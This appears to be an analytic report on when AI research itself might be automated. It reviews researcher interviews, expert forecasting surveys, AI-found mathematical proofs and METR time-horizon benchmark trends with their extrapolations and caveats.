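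The two people who expected little automation were also among those who thought that passing the tests would change little. As Owen points out, they may have expected AI's capabilities to improve about as fast as everyone else did, but they doubted that those capabilities would be useful. They thought real research depends on harder and more open-ended work than either test contained. The CUDA task had a clear error that the agent could reproduce. One of them said that help would be "infinitely more useful" with silent bugs, where the code throws no error but the results are mathematically wrong. Three of the others said, in effect, that easy bugs also take up time and that clearing them away could matter a good deal.

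Owen (2024) attributes the differences mostly to when researchers expect agents to manage the engineering, in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, the shorter account that Epoch AI published alongside the full report. New evidence might not settle the argument. If an agent passed both tests tomorrow, the four researchers in the middle would have to predict earlier dates, but the two pessimists could consistently say that nothing important had happened.

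The researchers also wanted different kinds of evidence. The two optimists favoured tests of agents working alone. Five people suggested measuring how much more researchers get done with AI tools, and the pessimists were the most emphatic about it. But one pessimist said the 20–50% ceiling was for AI that works beside a person, and that AI that replaced the person's labour might speed up research suddenly and by a lot.

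### How much eight people can tell us

Eight interviews are too few to show how common any of these views is. Owen didn't draw his eight at random from all AI researchers, and even if he had, finding two extreme optimists would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true share anywhere from 3% to 65%. The unanimous answer that engineering would be automated first is stronger evidence, but even with a random sample, up to 37% of researchers could disagree. The estimates of time saved were also guesses, which Owen calls approximate and speculative. He suggests recording researchers' screens to measure how they spend their time.

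The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave than for their predictions. In earlier surveys, researchers' estimates of when their whole job would be automated ranged from years to centuries, but the surveys didn't explain why. The interviews show that one person's estimate of 60% and another's of a few days refer to different jobs, and that someone pessimistic about automating research can be fairly optimistic about automating coding.

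### A larger group, a year later

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were in academia and five were elsewhere. Seventeen of the 25 described roughly the same progression, in which AI first speeds up researchers who still oversee everything, then handles parts of a project under human direction, and finally runs complete research cycles. A researcher at one of the leading companies thought that a model that was really good at coding would be "almost already very good" at ML research.

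The interviewees disagreed more about whether there is a clear path to AI that can match human AI researchers. In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) looks back on the interviews and counts 21 people who addressed the question directly. Twelve expected the existing trend, in which larger training runs produce more capable models, to continue until AI reached that level. The others saw major obstacles that only a breakthrough would overcome. People at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path, while academics were more divided.

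The interviewees explained this divide in several ways. Believers tend to join the companies, where they watch unreleased models improve. Companies also have investors to impress. Academics work in a culture that rewards criticism, and one PhD student said that anyone who raised such scenarios there risked looking like "a bit of a crackpot". We can't tell from these explanations which side is right. Seeing unreleased models helps people judge what AI can do, but it helps less in judging whether a result that impresses colleagues will also speed up research.

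Fifteen of the 25 researchers distinguished ideas from engineering and, as in 2024, often expected ideas to be harder. But two of them argued that the hard part is validation, because AI can already produce plenty of ideas but has trouble telling the good ones from the bad. Another PhD student made a similar point about ideas that change a whole field, which even experts often can't recognise in advance. Checkability is therefore a problem at the ideas stage too. An idea is even harder to check than an agent's code, because its value may not become clear until other people have built on it.

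Field himself argues that AI research will be automated sooner than other domains, partly because developers can automatically check whether code works ("it runs or it doesn't"). This argument is strong for ordinary programming but weaker for experiments, where code with a bug can run without errors and still produce wrong results.

Few interviewees in either study gave dates for particular milestones, but one company researcher in 2025 gave an estimate that implies one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their time horizon, which is the length of task, judged by how long it takes a skilled human, that an agent completes about half the time. The researcher assumed that this horizon would double every four months and estimated that it would reach 40 hours after about five doublings, which would be in spring 2027.

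Only 25 of the 182 researchers whom Field and his colleagues invited took part, and the team found some of those 25 by searching for papers on phrases such as "intelligence explosion". People who agree to talk about AI automating AI research probably take the idea more seriously than their colleagues do. Field alone identified the themes in the transcripts, and the team used Claude to sort people's positions into categories, so another reader might have counted somewhat differently. The interviews are a better guide to the range of informed opinion than to its average. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), which included five interviews, assumed full automation, so it addresses the consequences of automation rather than whether or when it will happen.

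### What people handed over in practice

Anthropic (2025) asked its own engineers and researchers what work they already delegated to Claude. It surveyed 132 of them in August 2025, when Claude Opus 4 was among its best available models, and interviewed 53. They used Claude in about 60% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of it. Their answers fit well with the argument about checking. They delegated tasks where "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort", and some of those whose tasks took longer with Claude said this was because they had to debug and clean up its code.

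Respondents also delegated work where mistakes would do little harm, and one included "research code" if it was throwaway. So a researcher might give an agent the code for a quick experiment whose result nobody will build on, even if the output is hard to check. More than half of the Claude Code use by the team that trains Claude was for building new features, and much of that was running extra experiments. The survey probably makes Claude look somewhat better than it is, because respondents gave their names to their employer and enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer.

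### Predictions that events have overtaken

Owen's interviewees made forecasts for the period up to August 2029, so it is too early to call any of them too optimistic. But some forecasts that AI would not be able to do something by then have already proved wrong.

One of the two pessimists said in 2024 that predicting the next token seemed "a far cry" from the behaviour that would unlock research, mathematical ability and first-rate software engineering. About a year later, as Field and colleagues note, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5 won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Developers had by then added a great deal of reinforcement learning to next-token prediction, so the remark may be partly defensible, but it was still far too cautious as a forecast of what AI would soon be able to do.

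Workers' own estimates also cast doubt on the same person's ceiling of 20 to 50%. Anthropic's staff reported an average productivity gain of 50% in August 2025, and 14% of them reported more than 100%. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early in 2026, who estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work and predicted that this multiple would reach 2.5 by March 2027. Such answers are hard to trust, because an earlier METR study found that experienced developers overestimated how much AI helped them. METR's own staff, who know that result well, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the new survey.

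Small company surveys are even weaker evidence. Anthropic relied mainly on the views of 16 employees when it judged whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace entry-level researchers. In its review of that judgement, METR (2026) objected to the sample size, the wording of the questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. If the ceiling has fallen, surveys alone cannot show by how much. The ceiling also applied only to assistance, and the researcher expressly left open what would happen if agents worked alone, as some people now let them do.

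Outsiders have provided better evidence against the pessimists. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about 15 employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that estimates of the pace range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis, and that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even so, the prediction that AI would do little for research looks wrong for at least one leading company, less than halfway through the five years.

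The predictions of the four researchers in the middle are harder to score. They expected better assistance and little full automation, and agents now clearly do more than suggest lines of code. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in August 2026 that Anthropic produces 80% of its code with Claude Code, but without knowing how closely people review that code, we can't tell whether this is full automation or very extensive assistance. Meanwhile, what the optimists predicted has begun to happen. Field describes a system built by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent changes the code, trains a model, decides whether to keep the change and starts again.

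The predicted order has held up better than the pace, with two qualifications. First, Owen had classed performance engineering as unclear, and according to Willison, OpenAI has since used one of its models to cut the cost of serving its systems by 20%. Such work has a measurable target, which makes it easy to check, and that would have been a good clue to its place in the order. Second, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that AI systems sometimes predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will work out. None of the eight had expected the main advances before 2029 to come in work on ideas, and they mostly haven't. But if AI's predictions become dependable, they will weaken the objection that AI can't tell good ideas from bad ones.

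The eight had put debugging among the easier tasks, but it still isn't fully automated. The same paper notes that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced people can solve, though it may take them hours or days. The pessimist had asked for help with bugs that throw no error, and these were still difficult after at least two more years of progress.

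## Do experts expect ML research to be automated later than other fields?

The 2024 and 2025 interviews covered only AI research, so they can't show whether experts expect it to be automated later than other work. No published survey seems to have asked anyone to compare ML experiments directly with web development. The closest substitutes are Epoch AI's ratings of four fields and a 2023 survey in which AI researchers forecast dozens of separate milestones. The researchers expected AI to build a website years before it could replicate an ML paper. But they also expected it to write ML papers before it could produce publishable mathematics, even though mathematics is easier to check.

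### Four fields and four obstacles

In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI rated software engineering, mathematics, molecular biology and weather prediction on four obstacles that could keep people from using AI even if it were capable enough. Reliability covers how often the AI makes mistakes, how easy its work is to check and how serious a mistake would be. Integration is how well AI fits into the way people already work. Cost includes running the AI and reorganising work around it. Specialist data is the material AI has to learn from. Molecular biology was rated twice, once for predicting how molecules behave and once for desk research, such as searching the literature and planning experiments.

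| Field | Reliability | Integration | Cost | Specialist data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | ✓✓ | ✓✓ | ✓✓ | ✓✓ |
| Mathematics | ✓ | ? | ✓✓ | ✓ |
| Molecular biology: prediction | ✘✘ | ✓✓ | ✓✓ | ✘✘ |
| Molecular biology: desk research | ✘ | ✓ | ✓✓ | ✓ |
| Weather prediction | ? | ✓✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

A tick means the obstacle looks manageable, a cross means it could prevent adoption, and a question mark means the answer is unclear. Double symbols mark more confident conclusions.

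Software gets two ticks for reliability because checks are quick and mistakes do little damage, while mathematics gets one. A wrong proof also does little damage, and checking a proof will probably take less time than the AI saves. But AI can make subtle errors, and mathematicians who received many AI proofs would have to rely on formalisation, which means writing proofs in a language that a program can check. Few of them worked that way in September 2025, so mathematics has a question mark under integration.

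In molecular biology, a model may predict that a molecule will bind to a certain protein, but someone has to test this in a laboratory. Predictions for arbitrary pairs of proteins produced many false positives, and Epoch AI found the error rates hard to characterise. A mistake can also go unnoticed for years, because a new drug typically spends eight years in trials and approval. About half of the candidates fail in each of three trial phases, so only about one in eight passes all three.

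The ratings also suggest that the importance of checkability can be overstated. Nobody can check tomorrow's weather forecast today, except by comparing it with a traditional simulation, yet weather services already use AI at scale. Protein prediction is rated worst for reliability but best for integration. In both fields, developers can test a model on thousands of past cases with known answers, such as old weather records or protein structures measured in laboratories. Users then know how often the model is right, even if they can't tell whether it is right this time. That is good enough for a tool whose output people weigh against other evidence, but less reassuring for an agent that acts on its own conclusions.

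The table has no separate row for ML experiments. Epoch AI counts them as software engineering and mentions their special difficulties only in a passage on expensive training runs and in the footnote on research code. The two ticks for reliability therefore describe work like repairing the shop page. A separate row for ML experiments would probably have worse ratings. Integration should be easy because researchers already work in code, but the checks are weaker and each one can require a training run. Specialist data might also be scarcer than it looks, since researchers publish far more successes than failures.

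The footnote also compares ML experiments with "other areas", but it cites only Owen's interviews. The eight researchers he interviewed disagreed about AI research, and their answers give little evidence of whether it will be automated later than biology or web development.

### Payment websites and ML papers

The 2023 survey comes closer to a comparison. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports forecasts from 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. A journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues came out in October 2025, but it uses the same answers, so its forecasts are now three years old. AlexChalk (2025) asked for something more recent on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that results from a 2024 edition "should be out soon", but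 they do not seem to have appeared.

The team asked when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks. A task counted as feasible once a well-resourced top lab could get AI to do it in less than a year. Each person answered for four tasks, which gave about 250 forecasts per task. Each forecast had three points, and each point paired a year with the probability that the task would be feasible by then. The team fitted a smooth curve to each forecast and averaged the curves for each task. The table gives the year by which the average reached 50%.

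| Task for AI, with no human help after the instructions | 50% chance by |
|---|---|
| Build a website that handles payments, including its security | 2028 |
| Fine-tune (further train) an open language model so that it scores higher on a set benchmark | 2028 |
| Find and patch a security flaw in a widely used open-source project | 2033 at the latest |
| Replicate a study from a leading ML conference | 2035 |
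| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | 2040 |
| Investigate a question in ML and write a paper good enough for a leading conference | 2042 |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, including choosing what to prove | 2045 |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2050 |

Respondents thus put the replication of an ML study at least seven years after the payment website, and original ML research at least 14 years after it. They expected fine-tuning, which is also ML work, as early as the website. Unlike the later ML tasks, fine-tuning has a fixed score to beat, so anyone can see whether the agent has succeeded. On this evidence, researchers expected work on open questions to be automated late, rather than ML work in general, as the checkability argument implies.

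However, the tasks also differ in size. A person can fine-tune a model in a day or so, while a conference paper takes months, so anyone who expected longer tasks to be automated later would have produced the same order. Checkability also explains the replication forecast poorly, because replication comes with a published answer to compare against, yet respondents still gave it a date of 2035. It explains the mathematical forecasts even less well, because a proof is far easier to verify than an ML result, yet respondents expected publishable theorems three years after publishable ML papers. Respondents may have judged tasks mostly by how hard they are for people.

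Grace and colleagues also asked when AI would be able to take over four whole occupations. AI researcher came last, after truck driver, retail salesperson and surgeon. Its date falls between 2050 and 2116, judging by its place in the ranking of all the milestones. Nearly one in ten of the people asked to give a year for AI researcher skipped the question, more than skipped any other. Respondents also named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. The most popular category was "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers, ahead of the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. But that category includes web developers as well as AI researchers, so the count doesn't distinguish between them.

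One obvious reason to discount these answers is that AI researchers know every awkward part of their own job but see surgery from the outside, so they may overestimate how long it will take to automate their own work compared with a surgeon's. Surgeons might well put the two jobs in the opposite order. Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, the researchers' forecasts also moved earlier for their own job but later for the other three occupations.

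### "All tasks" or "all occupations"

The forecast years in these surveys depend heavily on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. The average forecast gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. Yet the two questions are 69 years apart in the forecasts while describing nearly the same ability, since an AI that can do every task a surgeon does can do nearly all of a surgeon's job.

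The gap has appeared in more than one survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported a 2016 survey of 352 researchers, whose forecast for all occupations was 122 years. The team later calculated that the gap between the two questions was 77 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022.

Grace and colleagues say that they don't know why the answers differ, but they offer several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People may think of physical work when they read "occupation", or they may imagine employers replacing workers, although the question asked only what would be feasible. Those who answered about all occupations had also just considered four particular jobs and named one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job may well have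 led them to give a later date for the whole economy.

Making the definition less strict had surprisingly little effect. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) used a 2019 survey that asked when machines would beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. That should be much easier than beating everyone at everything, yet the paper reports a 50% chance by 2060, compared with 2058 for the stricter definition in the 2016 survey. The surveys had different respondents in different years, so the definition wasn't the only thing that changed. Still, if relaxing the definition changes almost nothing and replacing "tasks" with "occupations" adds decades, people probably aren't deriving their dates from the definitions.

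Forecasts also depend on whether people are asked for a year or a probability. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the raw answers from 2023. Respondents asked when AI would have a 50% chance of being able to do all tasks gave a median of 20 years. Others were asked how likely this was within a fixed number of years. Their median was 30% for 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years.

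Individual answers varied more than these averages did. Leaving out the lowest and highest 15% of answers, the time to a 50% chance ranged from 7 to 50 years for all tasks and from 20 to 200 years for all occupations. Across the two questions, that is a range of 2030 to 2223. A few people answered "never", which Grace and colleagues entered as 100 million years, raising the mean for all occupations to about 784,000 years. Adamczewski pooled the two questions and used the median to get 2073, though he had very low confidence that the median was the better choice. The same survey can therefore produce a headline date of 2047, 2073 or 2116, and he found that the media and other writers had mostly reported the earliest.

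Forecasts put AI writing ML papers in 2042 and doing the AI researcher's whole job at least eight years later. That gap could arise solely because the first date comes from a question about a task and the second from a question about an occupation, so it doesn't necessarily show how long AI will need to master the rest of the job. It is safer to compare a task with a task, such as the website with the ML paper, or an occupation with an occupation.

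### What mathematicians expected

Mathematics is a good test of the checkability argument because a program can check a proof completely. In the proof language Lean, the author states a theorem and writes out every step, and a small program accepts the proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from the earlier ones. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but that is usually much less work than following the proof. In terms of the delegation formula, checking takes little effort and the chance of missing an error is close to zero.

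In 2024 Epoch AI interviewed several prominent mathematicians about FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard problems with answers that a program can verify. Richard Borcherds guessed that AI would overtake humans at research in "about ten years or so", because he thought it would not happen within a year and almost certainly would within a hundred. Terence Tao called the hardest problems "extremely challenging" and thought that the only way to solve them in the near term without an expert in the area was to combine someone like a graduate student with an AI and algebra software. The mathematicians imagined that an AI able to solve such problems would check calculations, test conjectures and do routine technical work, while people decided where the research should go.

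Epoch AI was also cautious. In 2025 it gave an example of a task on which larger models had shown little improvement: proving a substantial new theorem without help. It considered it only plausible that AI would do this before 2030.

### The proofs of 2026

Respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues expected AI to need 27 years to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. AI took three years to solve one. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026). The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

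In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. Its models found the proof on 18 October, and it was formalised in Lean by the next day. This is some evidence that formalisation won't hold mathematicians up.

The same month, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Many results in computer science had assumed the hypothesis was true. Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. OpenAI's separate refutation came with a Lean proof. An ML result this surprising could easily have come from a bug, but here a program could confirm the proof, and researchers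 posted simpler versions within days.

These results don't settle every forecast. The survey's milestone for solving a famous problem required AI to do it without further human input, and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen it. The other two results don't depend on that dispute. Borcherds's ten years run until 2034, and his forecast was about research as a whole. People had posed all three questions long before AI answered them, but the survey's milestone for publishable theorems also required AI to choose what to prove, which is much harder to check than a proof. Respondents had expected AI to reach that milestone five years before it solved a famous problem.

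### Other reasons why mathematics might be ahead

The proofs came far sooner than the survey respondents had expected, and a natural explanation is that proofs are easy to check. But experts have been too cautious about other work as well. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected AI to score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030, and a model reached that score soon after the survey closed. If experts underestimate AI in every field, a large error in mathematics isn't evidence that ease of checking was the reason. To support that explanation, forecasts would have to be more accurate in fields where work is hard to check. The programming forecast doesn't test this, because solutions to programming problems are about as easy to check as proofs.

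Mathematics also has other advantages over biology. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a summary of the longer forecast, lists five reasons software engineering is easier to automate than drug research: faster trial and error, no laboratory work or clinical trials, few dangerous mistakes, easily checked results and plenty of training data. Mathematics shares most of these, so its lead over biology could come from any of them.

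Plentiful data is the weakest of the rival explanations. Many areas of mathematics have few papers, and mathematicians publish finished proofs without the failed attempts that led to them. Epoch AI listed this scarcity of data as a possible bottleneck. Developers can get around it by having AI generate proofs and keeping the correct ones, as with the specialised system AlphaProof, which trains by playing against itself in a formal language. But this works because a program can check the proofs, so where mathematics does have plentiful data, much of it exists because proofs can be checked.

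Heavy investment clearly mattered. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours add up to 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of continuous work by one agent. But AI companies have at least as much reason to spend money on AI research, which improves their products directly, so investment alone can't explain why famous mathematical problems would be solved before open-ended ML research is automated. Easy checking also makes this kind of spending worthwhile, because a company can let thousands of agents fail as long as it can recognise the one that succeeds.

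A more serious rival explanation is that mathematics needs no costly experiments. An agent can retry a proof at once, without a laboratory or a training run. Proofs are also easy to check, so we can't tell from mathematics alone which advantage matters more. Biology desk research is a better test, because it also needs no experiments. In Epoch AI's ratings, it matches mathematics on cost and data and does slightly better on integration, but it gets a cross for reliability because its results are hard to check. If being able to retry without experiments were enough, desk research should have advanced about as fast as mathematics. In 2025 Epoch AI described AI in this field as mostly a knowledgeable but error-prone search engine, with a few exciting results such as new uses for existing drugs. This slightly favours the view that easy checking matters more, but the description predates the proofs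 of 2026, and nobody has made the same comparison since.

ML research lacks both advantages. As a rough calculation, suppose that 10,000 agents spent 88 hours testing ML ideas, each on its own chip, with eight hours per experiment. They would finish 110,000 experiments. If none of the ideas worked and each test had a 5% chance of a false positive, 5,500 would still look like successes. Running those again would leave 275, and a third round would leave about 14. Weeding out false positives that arise by chance therefore takes fairly little extra compute, at least while experiments are this small. Errors caused by a bug in the scoring code are harder to remove, because the bug produces the same wrong result in every round.

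## What do benchmark trends predict, and how far can they be extended?

Besides surveying people about when AI will master a task, forecasters can give successive models the same tasks and extend the trend in their results. The best-known such trend is in METR's time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes about half the time. For software tasks, the horizon is now about a working week, and at the recent pace it would reach a working month during 2027. But the trend comes from tasks that a program can score, and an agent that fails half the time is of little use to a researcher who can't easily check its work.

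### From timed people to a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with a set of 170 tasks. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Rewriting a program that tests trading strategies, so that it runs 30 times faster on a graphics chip, takes eight hours.

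Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of how long the successful attempts took, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. If three people take 1, 2 and 32 hours, the ordinary average is nearly 12 hours and the geometric mean is 4.

Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Some tasks, such as those that involve training a model, produce a score instead. There, success means reaching a threshold based on human performance. The team then fitted a logistic curve to each model's results:

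*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a human, and *h* and the slope β come from the fit. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. β determines how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer.

The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, and agents usually finish them several times faster than people do. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which METR updates as it tests new models, reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

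Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line, which corresponds to a constant doubling time. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025. The doubling time was 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

### The series so far

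In January 2026, METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The table combines estimates from *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) with METR's later estimates for two stronger models.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (later version) | November 2023 | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
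| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The intervals widen because the strongest models rarely fail. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually solves. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, calls the benchmark nearly saturated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and doesn't take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the benchmark's 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. When METR added Mythos Preview to its page in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

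METR published new results in November 2026, on much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. One of the company researchers interviewed in 2025 had expected a 40-hour horizon in spring 2027, so the trend is about half a year ahead of that estimate.

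### From 16 hours to a month

A working month is 167 hours, or 10.4 times Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon, so the horizon has to double about 3.4 times to reach a month. At 105 days per doubling, which is close to the recent pace, that would take 355 days, until spring 2027. At the older pace of seven months per doubling, it would take about two years, until spring 2028.

The estimated doubling time depends on the year the trend line starts. On the enlarged set of tasks, METR found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The starting horizon for the projection is just as uncertain. The table shows how many months after March 2026 the month-long horizon would arrive, using the central estimate of the starting horizon and both ends of its interval.

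| Doubling time | If the horizon was 8.5 hours | If it was 16 hours | If it was 55 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 13 months | 10 months | 5 months |
| 105 days | 15 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 131 days | 18 months | 15 months | 7 months |
| 7 months | 30 months | 24 months | 11 months |

The results for GPT-6 Astra allow a rough check of the two paces. Epoch AI was already testing that model in October 2026, seven months after the Mythos Preview measurement. By then the horizon should have been 32 hours at the slow pace and about 65 at the fast one. A 40-hour week is somewhat nearer the slow pace, but the intervals are so wide that it hardly excludes either. From 40 hours, a one-month horizon is only 2.1 doublings away, which would take about seven and a half months at the pace Faisal reports.

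In their original 2025 forecast, Kwa and colleagues extended their own trend to a month-long horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Every date in the table is earlier than that range except the one for the slowest case, 30 months, which is September 2028.

Errors in the human times have a limited effect on the trend. If every task really takes twice as long as METR believes, every model's horizon doubles, which raises the trend line without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by adding the uncertainty in the human times to the analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or 1.2 doublings, which would shift the dates by about four months at the fast pace and eight at the slow one.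 ErnestScribbler names one bias that could change the slope. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the measured times for the long tasks are shorter than they would be for the people who did the easy ones.

Another problem is that equal multiples of human completion time may not be equal increases in difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the rapid growth in horizons between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came from crossing this easier range.

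The easy stretch can't explain the growth since then. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a one-hour horizon, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours roughly a year later. That is 3.6 doublings, or one about every 100 days. All of them fall in the range where Fithian found that difficulty does rise with length. The noise in the latest estimates is a better reason for doubt.

### What higher reliability costs

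Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but its 80% horizon, the length of task it completes four times in five, is only about 70 minutes. The first is 10.3 times the second, a gap of 3.4 doublings. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% therefore adds one year to the forecast at the fast pace and two at the slow one, the same as lengthening the task from 16 hours to a month. To reach a month, the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 would have to double 7.2 times, which would take until early 2028 at the fast pace and spring 2030 at the slow one.

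These two points also fix the slope of the logistic curve at β ≈ 0.6, and the curve then gives the horizon for any other success rate.

| Success rate | Horizon implied for Opus 4.6 | Doublings below the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 0 |
| 80% | 70 minutes | 3.4 |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 5.3 |
| 95% | 5 minutes | 7.1 |

The last two rows are only illustrations. METR doesn't publish horizons for very high success rates, because a few faulty tasks would distort them and measuring them well would require many more short tasks. It expects these horizons to grow at a similar pace, as the 50% and 80% horizons have. But for 2025 models, the 80% horizon was only four to six times shorter than the 50% one. Either reliability has lagged somewhat or the 12-hour estimate is too high, and the confidence interval is wide enough to allow either explanation.

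How reliable an agent must be depends on how well the person using it can check its work. In the invented sparse-attention example, the researcher would need 16 hours to write the prototype herself, and delegating it was no longer worthwhile once the agent failed more than 23% of the time. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours fails at half of such tasks. If its success rate falls with task length as Opus 4.6's does, it would need a 50% horizon of about 120 hours, nearly three doublings longer, to succeed at 77% of them. The developer with the shop page doesn't need to wait for those doublings, because she could delegate even if the agent's first attempt always failed.

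Low success rates can also be useful when results are easy to check. The same curve gives Opus 4.6 a 17% chance of completing a task that takes a person a month. If attempts were independent, ten of them would produce at least one success 84% of the time, but the extra attempts help only if the researcher can tell which one worked, for example with a proof checker. In practice the gain is smaller, because agents fail some tasks every time, as GPT-5 did.

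### Hours of a stranger to the project

METR's tasks come with complete instructions, and the people who attempt them have never seen the code. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer. An experienced member of the team would often need far less time. When Kwa and colleagues tested this on real repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The agents succeeded as often as the contractors' times predicted, but less often than the maintainers' times predicted.

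The 16 hours for the prototype are the researcher's own time, and she already knows the project. If a contractor would need five times as long, the prototype is an 80-hour task by METR's measure. The agent's time horizon would then need another 2.3 doublings, or 4.2 if the contractor would need 18 times as long.

Real work is also messier than benchmark tasks. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 features of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but improved at a similar pace on both. This suggests that messiness makes agents reach a given level of performance later but doesn't slow their improvement, at least among tasks tidy enough to be scored automatically. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of work, including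 self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. Time horizons grew exponentially there too, but from very different levels.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that these corrections are far too large to ignore. He compared horizons inferred from the METR trend with figures OpenAI and Google published for their models' performance on the companies' own work. At 80% success, the inferred horizon was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation implied.

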